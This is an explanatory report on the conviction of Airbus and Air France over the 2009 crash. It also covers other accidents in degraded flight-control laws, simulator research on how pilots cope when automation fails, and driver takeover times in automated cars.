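French prosecutors charged Airbus and Air France with involuntary manslaughter. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* explains that they had to prove both that the companies were negligent and that this negligence caused the crash. The first trial ended in 2023, when a lower court acquitted both companies because, although they had made mistakes, nobody had proved a causal link. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they then appealed against the acquittal.

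The appeal trial lasted eight weeks, from September to December 2025, and this time the prosecutors asked for the maximum fine. They focused on poor training and the companies' failure to follow up earlier incidents. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum, €225,000. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had failed to consider the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

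Both companies deny criminal liability, and The Standard reports that they blame pilot error. The two courts disagreed about whether the pilots' mistakes broke the causal link between the companies' negligence and the crash. A mistake that any competent crew would have avoided can be treated as a separate cause that breaks the link. But if poor training and confusing displays made the mistake more likely, it is a result of the companies' negligence. The crews in all 13 earlier events kept control, which supports the companies' case. The TAM flight and the repeated neglect of the procedure help the prosecution, because they made a bad response foreseeable.

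The appeal court's reasoning about the chain of causes fits the technical evidence better than the view that the pilots' errors were an isolated cause. The phrase "solely and entirely" is harder to accept as a description of events in the cockpit, since the simulation showed that one pilot's inputs caused the climb. It makes more sense as a statement about legal responsibility, which BEA did not set out to determine.

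Besides the pilots' actions, BEA's accident report listed the missing high-altitude training, the unclear displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents among its explanations for the crash. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* describes the report as focused mainly on the pilots and contrasts it with the court's wide view of the causes, but the difference is smaller than the article suggests. Analysts told Reuters that the ruling was unlikely to change regulators' views of the crash.

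Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, which reviews points of law rather than what happened in the cockpit. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial is possible if the court finds fault with the verdict.

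## What do other flights in degraded control laws show?

The Air France 447 crew had false airspeeds and a stall warning that kept stopping. In December 2014, an A320 crew also stalled from cruise in alternate law, but their failure was electrical and their stall warning sounded almost continuously. Three later flights ran into trouble, one after lightning, one during pilot training and one after faulty maintenance.

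### Indonesia AirAsia 8501

The A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore on 28 December 2014 with 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint kept disabling its rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. The aircraft's maintenance records for the year list 23 problems with the limiter, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Technicians usually reset a computer in response.

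On this flight the limiter failed four times in 15 minutes. After each of the first three failures, the crew followed the procedure on the central screen and switched the two computers that control the rudder off and on, one at a time. The flight data recorder shows a different pattern after the fourth failure, similar to one from three days earlier, when someone pulled those computers' circuit breakers while the same aircraft was on the ground with the same captain. That day, the captain had asked an engineer whether he could do this reset himself. The engineer replied that he could reset whenever the instruction appeared on the screen.

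The first computer dropped out, and the second followed 17 seconds later. The aircraft then changed to alternate law.

| Seconds after the change of law | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot and autothrust disconnect; the rudder moves 2° left and the aircraft starts rolling left, up to 54° |
| 9 | The first officer, who is flying, first moves his stick |
| 19 | The captain moves his stick for two seconds |
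| 34 | The stall warning starts |
| 45 | The captain begins a continuous stick input |
| 57 | The aircraft peaks at 38,500 feet, banked 104° to the left |
| 231 | The recording ends close to the sea |

On the A320, roll control is always direct in alternate law, so the pilots had to counter the roll themselves. The breaker for the second computer is behind the first officer's seat, which may help explain why the captain took 19 seconds to touch his stick.

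An aircraft banked at 54° needs 1.7 g to hold its altitude, so some back stick was natural, but the first officer pulled far more than this required. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute, and his stick stayed mostly at full nose-up until the end. By 29,000 feet the wings and nose were level, yet the angle of attack was about 40° and the aircraft was falling at around 12,000 feet per minute. An Airbus adds the two pilots' stick inputs together unless one of them presses a takeover button, so without the button, the captain could at best have cancelled the pull by pushing forward.

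All 162 people on board died. KNKT found no sign that the weather had affected the aircraft, and concluded that the stall was beyond the crew's ability to recover. The captain had 20,537 flying hours, and his A320 course had included stall recovery in alternate law in a simulator, but at high altitude only as a demonstration. He had trained in recovering from extreme attitudes on the Boeing 737 but not on the A320.

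Another pilot held the nose up through a long stall, as in Air France 447, but after quite a different failure. This weakens any explanation of Air France 447 that relies only on its false speed readings and its flight director, though the two pilots may have made the same mistake for different reasons.

### Aeroflot 1492

On 5 May 2019, a Superjet 100, a Russian fly-by-wire regional jet, took off from Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport for Murmansk. The Interstate Aviation Committee investigated the accident, and its page *RRJ-95B RA-89098 05.05.2019* (2019) lists 73 passengers and five crew on board. Forty passengers and one crew member died.

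AeroInside's *Aeroflot SU95 at Moscow on May 5th 2019, aircraft bursts into flames* reproduces much of the interim report. The crew flew into an active thunderstorm area without asking to avoid it. At about 8,900 feet, an electrical discharge probably restarted the units that collect data for other systems. The autopilot disconnected and a voice announced "direct mode". According to Aviacionline's *Informe final*, the discharge also disabled the main radio. The recorded data was corrupted for only 15 seconds, but the aircraft stayed in direct mode until it landed 22 minutes later.

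The captain took the stick about four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and his inputs were large from the start. He moved the stick sideways more than ten times in 18 seconds to set a bank of about 20°. He later strayed more than 200 feet from his altitude while circling at 600 metres to prepare for the landing, and he remarked on the deviation.

Under the direct-mode checklist, which the first officer read out, the crew had to fly smoothly, trim by hand and set the speedbrakes to full after touchdown. These panels reduce lift, which helps keep the aircraft on the ground, but they do not extend automatically in direct mode. The crew armed the automatic system anyway and never extended the speedbrakes by hand. On the final approach, the crew did not discuss a windshear warning, which pilots may disregard under the handbook only if they are sure there is no danger. The aircraft then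 sank below the glide path, and the captain added power. It arrived over the runway at 170 knots instead of 155.

As he raised the nose to land, he began moving the stick back and forth, further each time, until it was reaching both stops. The aircraft hit the runway three times in about five seconds:

1. The first touchdown measured at least 2.55 g, and the aircraft bounced no more than 2 metres. The captain held the stick fully forward.
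2. The nose wheel struck first, at no less than 5.85 g, and the aircraft bounced 5 to 6 metres. The impact broke the pins that attach the main landing gear to the wing.
3. The last touchdown measured at least 5 g. The landing gear collapsed, the fuel tanks ruptured and the fuel caught fire.

The designers had calculated the airframe's strength for 3.75 g, so the first touchdown was survivable. Before the last touchdown, the captain selected reverse thrust and then take-off thrust, apparently to go around, but the reverser doors were still open.

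The final report, released in March 2025, gives the captain's stick movements as the cause, according to Interfax's *SJ-100 crash at Sheremetyevo in 2019 caused by 'uncoordinated' pilot actions* (2025). The contributing factors include ineffective training for direct mode, unclear manuals, the captain's stress and his deliberate descent below the glide path. A Russian court had sentenced him to six years in a penal settlement almost two years earlier.

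Aeroflot and the regulator, Rosaviatsia, both dissented. According to FlightGlobal, Aeroflot argued that the regulator had approved its training, and that the technical documents behind the programme contained little about direct law beyond an instruction to control the aircraft "smoothly". The airline also said that it had discussed three cases of direct-mode flying in August 2015 and changed its simulator training afterwards. In its view, direct law adds so much work that even regular simulator practice cannot fully solve the problem. Rosaviatsia defended the content of the training and blamed how instructors assessed whether pilots had reached the required skill. The investigators rejected both opinions. They said that Aeroflot's version would blame the crash solely on a stability problem that testing had missed, which contradicted the facts.

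According to the interim report, the same captain had made much smaller stick movements when landing by hand in normal mode, and other Aeroflot crews had made similar "sweeping" movements when landing in direct mode. This counts against blaming the accident on the captain alone. It is equally consistent with poor training and with an aircraft that is hard to land in direct mode, and both may be true. Russia's Investigative Committee, which sent the criminal case against the captain to prosecutors, argued in 2020 that the aircraft had responded adequately to his inputs. That is a good argument against a malfunction, but an aircraft can respond correctly to every input and still lead pilots to overcorrect, a tendency that test pilots assess using handling qualities ratings.

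Aeroflot's other objection concerned the fire. Its representative argued that the Superjet breaks a rule that landing gear failing from overload must not cause a dangerous fuel leak. According to the interim report, the tanks survived the impact that broke the pins and leaked only after the next one, and the rules did not require designers to study further impacts once the gear had failed. The manufacturer's parent company said the investigators had found no design flaw that would prevent the type from flying.

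### The A320 at Tallinn

On 28 February 2018, an instructor was taking four students in turn through touch-and-go landings at Tallinn. The Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau's *Accident, Loss of Control with Airbus A320-214 near Tallinn Airport on 28.02.2018* (2019) traces the accident to his use of the trim wheel on every landing. The stabiliser returns to zero by itself after touchdown, so he held the wheel at the setting needed for the next take-off, as Airbus's training manual prescribes. A mechanism should then let the computers follow the position he set, but on this aircraft it contained the wrong lubricating oil and worked only intermittently.

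One or both of the two computers that normally control pitch registered the result as a fault and stopped controlling pitch. This happened on eight touch-and-goes before the accident, and on four of these the aircraft changed to alternate law. The crew got normal law back each time by resetting a computer in level flight, but after one of the faults they left the first computer off.

On the fourth student's third touch-and-go, the second computer also dropped out, and pitch control passed to two computers of a different type. The left landing gear leg then briefly extended as the weight came off it, and a design flaw allowed this one event to remove both of those computers from pitch control. Alternate law had lasted about a second. Airbus uses different types of computer to prevent a common-mode failure, but the computers of each type shared a weakness, and both weaknesses affected this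 flight.

The sidestick still controlled roll, but pitch was now in backup control, which left the pilots only the trim wheel and engine thrust. Their displays showed "MAN PITCH TRIM ONLY" in red. The student was pulling back, but the nose was not rising. The instructor took over and held his own stick almost fully back for 14 seconds, with no effect. The aircraft rose to 48 feet, sank with its wheels retracting and struck the ground on its engines at 192 knots. It then climbed steeply.

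Thirty-two seconds after the message appeared, a safety pilot sitting behind the student read it aloud. The instructor began to use the trim wheel and thrust. His first correction was too strong, and the aircraft dived from 1,590 feet at 7,200 feet per minute with its nose more than 25° down. He stopped the dive at about 600 feet and had the aircraft fairly steady 73 seconds after the message appeared.

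One engine was on fire, and both stopped within 20 seconds of each other during the approach. The aircraft touched down about 150 metres short of the runway, burst its tyres and slid to a stop beside the runway edge. Two of the seven people on board had minor injuries. The landing took great skill, because Airbus does not intend the backup for landing. The pilots were helped by still having roll control, which they would have lost if all the computers had failed.

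The Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau also lists the instructor's decision to continue after repeated faults as a cause. It suggests that unclear rules for training flights and pressure to finish the programme may have influenced him. The AirAsia crew had also cleared a recurring fault several times before it led to something worse. A successful reset is poor evidence that a fault has gone. In both cases, the next failure came when the crew was less able to deal with it.

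### Air Astana 1388

The crew of an Embraer 190 lost control after taking off from Alverca, near Lisbon, on 11 November 2018 with six people on board. No flight control computer had failed. Halldale quotes the final report of Portugal's accident investigators, who found that staff had installed the aileron cables incorrectly during heavy maintenance, so the ailerons moved the wrong way. FlightGlobal's *Maintenance firm clashes with inquiry over severe E190 loss-of-control incident* reports that the maintenance company, OGMA, disputes the investigators' conclusions.

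The cockpit displays showed no failure. The crew still selected direct mode, and control improved but did not return to normal, according to an official notice by GPIAAF, the Portuguese investigators. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Embraer ERJ-190LR (ERJ-190-100 LR) P4-KCJ, Sunday 11 November 2018* reports that the crew at one stage planned to ditch in the sea. They diverted to Beja instead and everyone survived, but the aircraft never flew again.

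The cables were still crossed in direct mode, but the mode probably helped by removing the flight control modules' automatic commands, which were suited to an aircraft with correctly connected controls. On Qantas 72, a simpler law also removed a function that was making the situation worse, although the computers made that change.

### What four flights can show

| Flight | Trigger and law | Time available | Height available | Preparation | Outcome |
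|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirAsia 8501 | Power interruption to two computers; alternate law | 34 seconds to the stall warning | 32,000 feet | Captain had recovered from stalls in alternate law in a simulator | All 162 died |
| Aeroflot 1492 | Lightning; direct mode | 22 minutes to the landing | 8,900 feet, but almost none during the bounces | Approved training that investigators judged ineffective | 41 of 78 died |
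| Tallinn A320 | Trim mechanism and a design flaw; backup control in pitch | 18 seconds to the impact | None | Instructor with 13,500 hours on the A320 | All 7 survived |
| Air Astana 1388 | Crossed aileron cables; crew selected direct mode | Enough to discuss options | Little at first | Crew worked out the step in flight | All 6 survived |

The AirAsia crew died despite having height to recover, and the Aeroflot crew failed to land safely despite 22 minutes of practice in the air. The Tallinn crew had neither height nor time but survived, partly by luck, because the aircraft hit the ground at a shallow angle and could still climb. So neither a high altitude nor a long warning is enough to keep a flight safe, and a crew can sometimes survive without either. As the Aeroflot case shows, a long warning may help little because the hardest part of the flight comes in a few seconds at landing.

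Both surviving crews had an extra person in the cockpit. At Tallinn he read out the key message, and on the Embraer the pilots discussed their options with him. An extra person does not determine the outcome by itself, because the A320 lost near Perpignan also had a third pilot in the cockpit, and he told the captain to keep slowing down.

These flights cannot show which control law is the most dangerous because their triggers, aircraft and tasks differ too much. Two losses and two recoveries also do not show how likely recovery is.

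### Reversions that nobody investigates

All four aircraft were destroyed or written off, including the two whose crews recovered. These flights were unusual, because ordinarily the law changes, the crew lands and technicians replace a part. An Azimuth Airlines Superjet had such an ordinary reversion in February 2021. AeroInside's *Azimuth SU95 at Kazan on Feb 4th 2021, flight control problems* (2021) lists five cockpit messages, including one for direct mode, and records that the aircraft left Kazan again after 21.5 hours. The four earlier changes to alternate law at Tallinn would probably have attracted even less notice if the day had ended normally.

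A simple calculation shows how much this can distort the picture. Let p be the chance that a reversion ends in an accident, and r the fraction of uneventful reversions that investigators study. If they study every accident, the share of accidents among the cases they study is

p / (p + (1 − p) r)

Suppose one reversion in 1,000 ends in an accident, and investigators study one in 1,000 of the others. About half of the published cases will then be accidents, even though 99.9% of reversions end without one. These numbers are invented, but they show why readers can learn almost nothing about the risk of an accident from published cases unless they know what share of the reversions that ended safely was studied.

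The accounts of these four flights don't supply the missing figure. The Interstate Aviation Committee says it analysed earlier in-flight changes to direct mode on the Superjet, but its page doesn't give the number. The three Aeroflot cases from 2015 are ones the airline chose to discuss, and they come without a number of flights. The estimate of one loss of airspeed per million hours on the A330 covers only one of many triggers. The 13 earlier airspeed events are a better sample in one respect, because BEA chose them for their data and not their outcome. All 13 crews kept control, but 13 is a small sample. Researchers would need about 3,000 reversions without an accident to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 ends in one.

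Airlines could probably count their flights in degraded control laws. The flight data recorder on the AirAsia A320 stored whether normal or direct law was active in pitch, so an airline that analyses its recordings could find each change. It might miss very brief changes, since the Tallinn recorder sampled only once a second. A useful count would separate the laws and the phases of flight, because an hour of cruise in alternate law is a very different task from a landing in direct law.

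Investigators don't need such a rate to find a design fault. One flight showed that a single movement of the landing gear could take two of the A320's computers out of pitch control. But judging how well pilots cope requires knowing about the uneventful flights too. In the Aeroflot dispute, for example, the captain's own skill and stress explain more of the accident if most crews land a Superjet smoothly in direct mode, while the training or the aircraft explains more if most crews sweep the stick from side to side or back and forth.

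## Why do trained pilots struggle when control comes back suddenly?

An accident shows how only one crew handled a failure, so several researchers have used simulators to give many pilots the same failure and find out why experienced crews sometimes fly badly just after the automation disconnects. Much of this work relates to an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, then at University College London, made five years before the A320 entered service.

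### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

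Bainbridge argues that such an operator is worse prepared to take over than someone who controls the plant by hand all day:

- Manual skill fades without practice, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An operator who takes over may set the process oscillating, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.
- Knowledge of the system fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. They also learn this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
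- A person in control has a running picture of what the process is doing and will do next. This picture takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an operator who must act within seconds has no such time.
- Even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong, so the task needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

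Bainbridge's operator returns to a task they once knew. A pilot whose aircraft reverts to alternate 2 or direct law faces a further difficulty, which Bainbridge did not discuss, because the aircraft now responds differently from the one they usually fly by hand. Practice in normal law maintains a sense of how far to move the stick, but that sense may be wrong for the degraded law.

She also argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it can no longer compensate. Alternate law does not follow this advice well, since its pitch handling feels like that of normal law. But a sudden change in handling at 35,000 feet would also be dangerous. An aircraft can better follow her advice by keeping the handling smooth and making the announcement of the change hard to miss.

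### Hand-flying lasts longer than reasoning

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They used different amounts of automation to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away. A second pilot carried out routine tasks but gave no advice.

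The pilots mostly flew well by hand. Without autopilot or flight director, they strayed off course in one of 48 cases during the arrival and missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven of 48, compared with four on full autopilot. They did worse during the busy missed approach, missing 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two manual conditions. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off.

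Pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. When Casner and colleagues took away the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot finished without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after the missed approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots had trouble working out where they were and what came next, although nearly all still remembered how to use the equipment to tune and follow a radio beacon.

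The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly switched off the warnings that would have identified them.

| Fault | Pilots who noticed | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
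| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The airspeed fault is the closest of these to Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots worked out what was wrong, but 15 also followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half of the pilots had at most two such warnings, and the others had four to 13. Fourteen took the essential step of lowering the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Diagnosing the fault was therefore not enough to keep the aircraft away from a stall, though some pilots may have diagnosed it only after the first warning.

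Casner and colleagues could not show that automation caused the weaknesses, because they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) provide better evidence of forgetting. They trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills had held up well, but the pilots had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Both studies found the same pattern, although four months without flying differs from years of flying with an autopilot.

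Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found a greater loss of hand-flying skill than Casner and colleagues did. In their study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a simulated landing approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in service. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the size of every deviation, so they could detect a loss of precision well before it became an operational problem.

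About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when the pilots flew without autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the automation works lose the ability to reason about the flight when the automation fails.

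That is a plausible reading, but with only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.8 for the first correlation and about 0.4 to 0.9 for the second. Being tired or bored on the day might also cause a pilot both to daydream and to fly badly.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Airline pilots traditionally practise emergencies that they know are coming. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots on these familiar training events and on the same kinds of event presented without warning. The pilots responded well to the events they expected. When the events came unannounced, the pilots responded more slowly and less appropriately, and their responses varied much more from pilot to pilot.

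In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) ran a more tightly controlled test and checked whether the pilots were surprised, which the 2013 study had not reported doing. Twenty airline pilots refreshed their stall recovery and practised on eight upsets in a moving simulator. Each then went through the same stall twice. Each time, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator moved the trim nose-up.

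Before one of these stalls, the researchers told the pilots what would happen. Before the other, they said that a new part of the experiment, on spatial disorientation, had begun. Just as this unexpected stall started, they asked the pilots to look down and rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots experienced it first.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
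|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose promptly, and enough to keep the stall warning from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Trim nose-down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Altogether, the pilots completed 46 of 80 steps when they expected the stall and 20 of 80 when they did not. Fourteen pilots did worse when surprised and none did better. All the pilots still recovered without dramatic height loss, losing an average of 1,693 feet in the unexpected stall and 1,508 feet in the expected one.

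Lost skill cannot explain the gap, because the same pilots had practised the same recovery minutes earlier. The distraction may explain part of it. The surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, partly because they were looking away. The simulated stall made one wing drop if the pilot did not stop it, so the aircraft was more likely to be rolling by the time a surprised pilot looked up. Pilots were then more tempted to correct the roll first, and this was the step with the largest difference. Distracting the pilots in both runs would have made the comparison fairer.

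None of the 20 pilots noticed that the trim had moved. The simulator's trim wheels were silent, but the result is still striking because an unnoticed nose-up trim setting led to the loss of control near Perpignan.

### Startle, awareness and two kinds of skill

Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to something intense, such as a loud bang. The muscles tighten, the heart speeds up and the person stops what they were doing. Surprise is the recognition that events do not match expectations. It can last much longer, because the person has to work out a new understanding before acting sensibly. A slow, quiet failure can surprise a pilot without startling them. Accident reports often combine startle, surprise, lost awareness and lost skill in one explanation, although each calls for a different remedy.

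The results from Landman and colleagues suggest that surprise played a larger role than startle. On a 0–10 scale, pilots' surprise ratings rose from 1.4 in the expected stall to 8.4 in the unexpected one, while their startle ratings rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the two stalls, and heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both. Performance dropped sharply in the unexpected stall with little sign of extra stress. The experiment cannot rule out startle, because startle ratings also rose and a simulator cannot frighten a pilot the way a real stall at night would.

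Startle is a better explanation for the first few seconds. Lacagnina (2012) reports in *Sustained Stall* that BEA attributed the excessive first inputs on Air France 447 to the startle effect and emotional shock, but not the long pull that followed. A reflex ends too quickly to explain such a long pull.

Research on many kinds of automation supports the case for lost awareness. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments and found that as automation took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned. But they knew less about the state of the system and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do, and an autopilot is well past that point.

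This supports Bainbridge's claim about the running picture, but the claim fits some reversions better than others. The Air France copilots had been following the flight but did not understand the failure, and paying more attention to the autopilot beforehand would not have helped them understand it.

Among airline pilots, the best direct evidence is for decayed reasoning skill, and it comes from tests with navigation and instrument faults in the 747 simulator. There is less direct evidence for decayed hand-flying skill. But the 747 and landing-approach experiments both tested ordinary handling at low or moderate altitude, so they cannot show how well a pilot would control roll in alternate 2 law at 35,000 feet, where the controls are more sensitive and the margins are smaller.

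The Air France copilots had never practised manual flying at high altitude, so "decay" may be the wrong word for their lack of skill at it. Occasional practice can restore a skill that has faded, but a pilot who never had the skill needs to be taught it from the beginning.

### Changing how pilots train

The main US reforms followed another stall, the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in February 2009. The crew let the aircraft slow down on approach to Buffalo, New York. The stall warning surprised them, the captain pulled back on the controls, and 50 people died. An FAA timeline lists the accident, a US law on pilot training, and then new rules and guidance, first on stalls and later on upsets, in which an aircraft goes far outside its normal attitude or speed. US airlines must now train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly manually without reliable airspeed readings.

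The recovery procedure has also changed since the Perpignan accident. In the FAA's 2015 version, the pilot disconnects the automation, lowers the nose until the stall signs stop, levels the wings and only then adds thrust as needed. Lowering the nose first works at any altitude, including in cruise, where adding thrust first does little because the engines have little power to spare.

The FAA and EASA recommend that this training include surprise. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. PsyPost describes an experiment in which Landman and her colleagues taught 20 airline pilots to fly an unfamiliar aircraft. Pilots who had trained on unpredictable exercises later managed thrust and airspeed better in a surprising situation than those who had trained on predictable ones.

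Instructors disagree about how far a stall exercise should go. Pilots who deliberately fly through the warnings into a full stall learn what one feels like, but they might also learn to tolerate warnings. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises, lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested this by dividing 40 airline pilots into two groups. One group slowed the aircraft into each stall themselves, while the other began each exercise with the warning already active and had to recover at once.

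After the training, the two groups reacted to a surprise stall in 2.4 and 2.5 seconds, so there was no sign that pilots had learned to ignore the warnings by flying past them. The pilots who had flown into the stalls themselves pushed forward less sharply than before their training, but felt more time pressure. Landman and colleagues see an overall benefit. But a gentler push is not always a better recovery, so the results support only the narrower conclusion that letting pilots experience the whole stall does no obvious harm.

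These experiments tested pilots soon after training, often in the same simulator. They do not show whether the benefit lasts through the months between an airline pilot's training sessions, and reasoning skills fade fastest.

Practising specific failures also has limits. In the 747 experiment, pilots who reported airline training on puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than those who reported none. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should learn general strategies and practise solving problems with the information they have. Holding a known pitch and thrust after losing airspeed readings is one such strategy, because it works without an exact diagnosis.

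Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift to maintain hand-flying skills. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment already did something similar, at least sometimes flying without the autopilot but following the flight director. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the flight director still calculates what the pilot should do. Switching it off as well gives practice in reading the instruments, which a crew needs after losing airspeed readings, but not in flying under a degraded law. Pilots therefore still need simulator sessions in alternate law at cruise altitude. There seems to be no published trial comparing pilots with and without such sessions, though one would be fairly simple to run.

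### Ten seconds to calm down

Several airlines teach pilots a routine for managing their reaction. EASA funded the development of one and tried the training on 40 KLM pilots in simulators. It helped them to call out facts before drawing conclusions. One large European airline has taught its own version, the "reset method", since 2017. The pilot announces a reset, presses back into the seat, breathes slowly, tenses and relaxes the shoulders and arms, and checks how the other pilot is coping.

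In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) asked 239 of the airline's pilots about using the method on real flights. Of the 217 who had been startled or surprised, 85 (39%) had used it. Another 56 said they had not been familiar with it, in some cases because the event happened before the airline introduced it. Excluding those 56, about half had used it. Most users found it moderately or very useful, and reported less stress and somewhat better decisions.

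This survey is weaker evidence than an experiment, although it is recent and comes from real flights. Only about 7% of the airline's pilots replied, instructors were over-represented, and two of the researchers work for the airline. It measured what pilots remembered and believed, so it can't show that they flew better.

Vlaskamp and colleagues identify a "startle paradox", in which the method is hardest to apply when it would help most. Among pilots who had not used it, 17% said they had needed to act urgently. Of eight situations, the pilots rated an upset as the hardest for applying the method, and about one in ten thought it might do harm during one.

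The airline's procedure deals with this by placing the reset after the crew has the flight path under control, which is sensible but limits what the method can do. It may prevent a hurried diagnosis, such as shutting down the wrong engine. It would not have stopped the first pull on Air France 447, and strictly it would never have applied on that flight, because the crew never had the flight path under control. The researchers recommend a shorter version. Checking the other pilot is the step most worth keeping, because pilots used it most and a startled person is often the last to recognise their own state.

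### Automation still prevents more accidents than it causes

None of this shows that airliners would be safer with less automation. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents on aircraft with envelope protection. This is a manufacturer's comparison, but even a much smaller reduction would outweigh a large loss of skill, because pilots so rarely have to take over after a failure.

Take the earlier estimate that an A330 loses its airspeed data in cruise once in a million flight hours. Suppose that well-practised pilots would crash in one of 1,000 such failures, and that dependence on automation has made this ten times worse. The extra accident rate is

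10⁻⁶ × (1/100 − 1/1,000) = 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

or about one accident in 110 million hours. If the automation prevents more than one accident in that time, it makes flying safer overall. The crash probabilities are invented and the sum covers only one kind of failure, but even ten such failures would add only about one accident in 11 million hours.

Automation may be preventing loss-of-control accidents even though, as its critics often point out, these have become the largest category of fatal airline accidents. If loss-of-control accidents fell from 20 to 10 over some period while all others fell from 80 to 10, loss of control would rise from a fifth of the total to half.

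Bainbridge argued that automation moves the difficulty to the occasions when it fails, and that someone has to pay to prepare people for them. She did not argue for removing it. Automation saves airlines money and lives on every flight it handles well. Regular simulator training in alternate law, with unannounced failures, would cost little compared with those savings.

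## How does a takeover request in a car compare?

A takeover request is a signal from an automated car that the driver must resume driving. It puts the driver in a similar position to a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected, except that the driver may have been reading or playing a game. Researchers have timed thousands of drivers in this situation, nearly all of them in simulators.

### Who has to watch the road

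The usual scale for car automation comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, describe the three levels that matter here:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road continuously and be able to take over at any time.
- Level 3: the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks, and the car has to ask with some time to spare.
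- Level 4: the car does not need a driver as its fallback. If nobody takes over, it reduces the risk by itself, for example by stopping.

The UN regulation on Level 2 assistance leaves responsibility with the driver, who has to watch a system that rarely needs intervention. This is roughly the job that Bainbridge thought people do badly. At Level 3, drivers no longer have to monitor the system, but they must switch from another activity back to driving within seconds of a takeover request.

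### How quickly drivers respond

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an early and influential experiment in a BMW simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while the driver did a visual search task on a screen. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. Then the vehicle in front swerved away, revealing a crash in the lane ahead. As it did, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would have hit the crash. The next lane was free. The researchers compared 28 of these drivers with 13 who met the same crash while driving by hand, without a tone.

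| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.06 s (standard deviation 0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Peak acceleration, drivers returning from automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, drivers already driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

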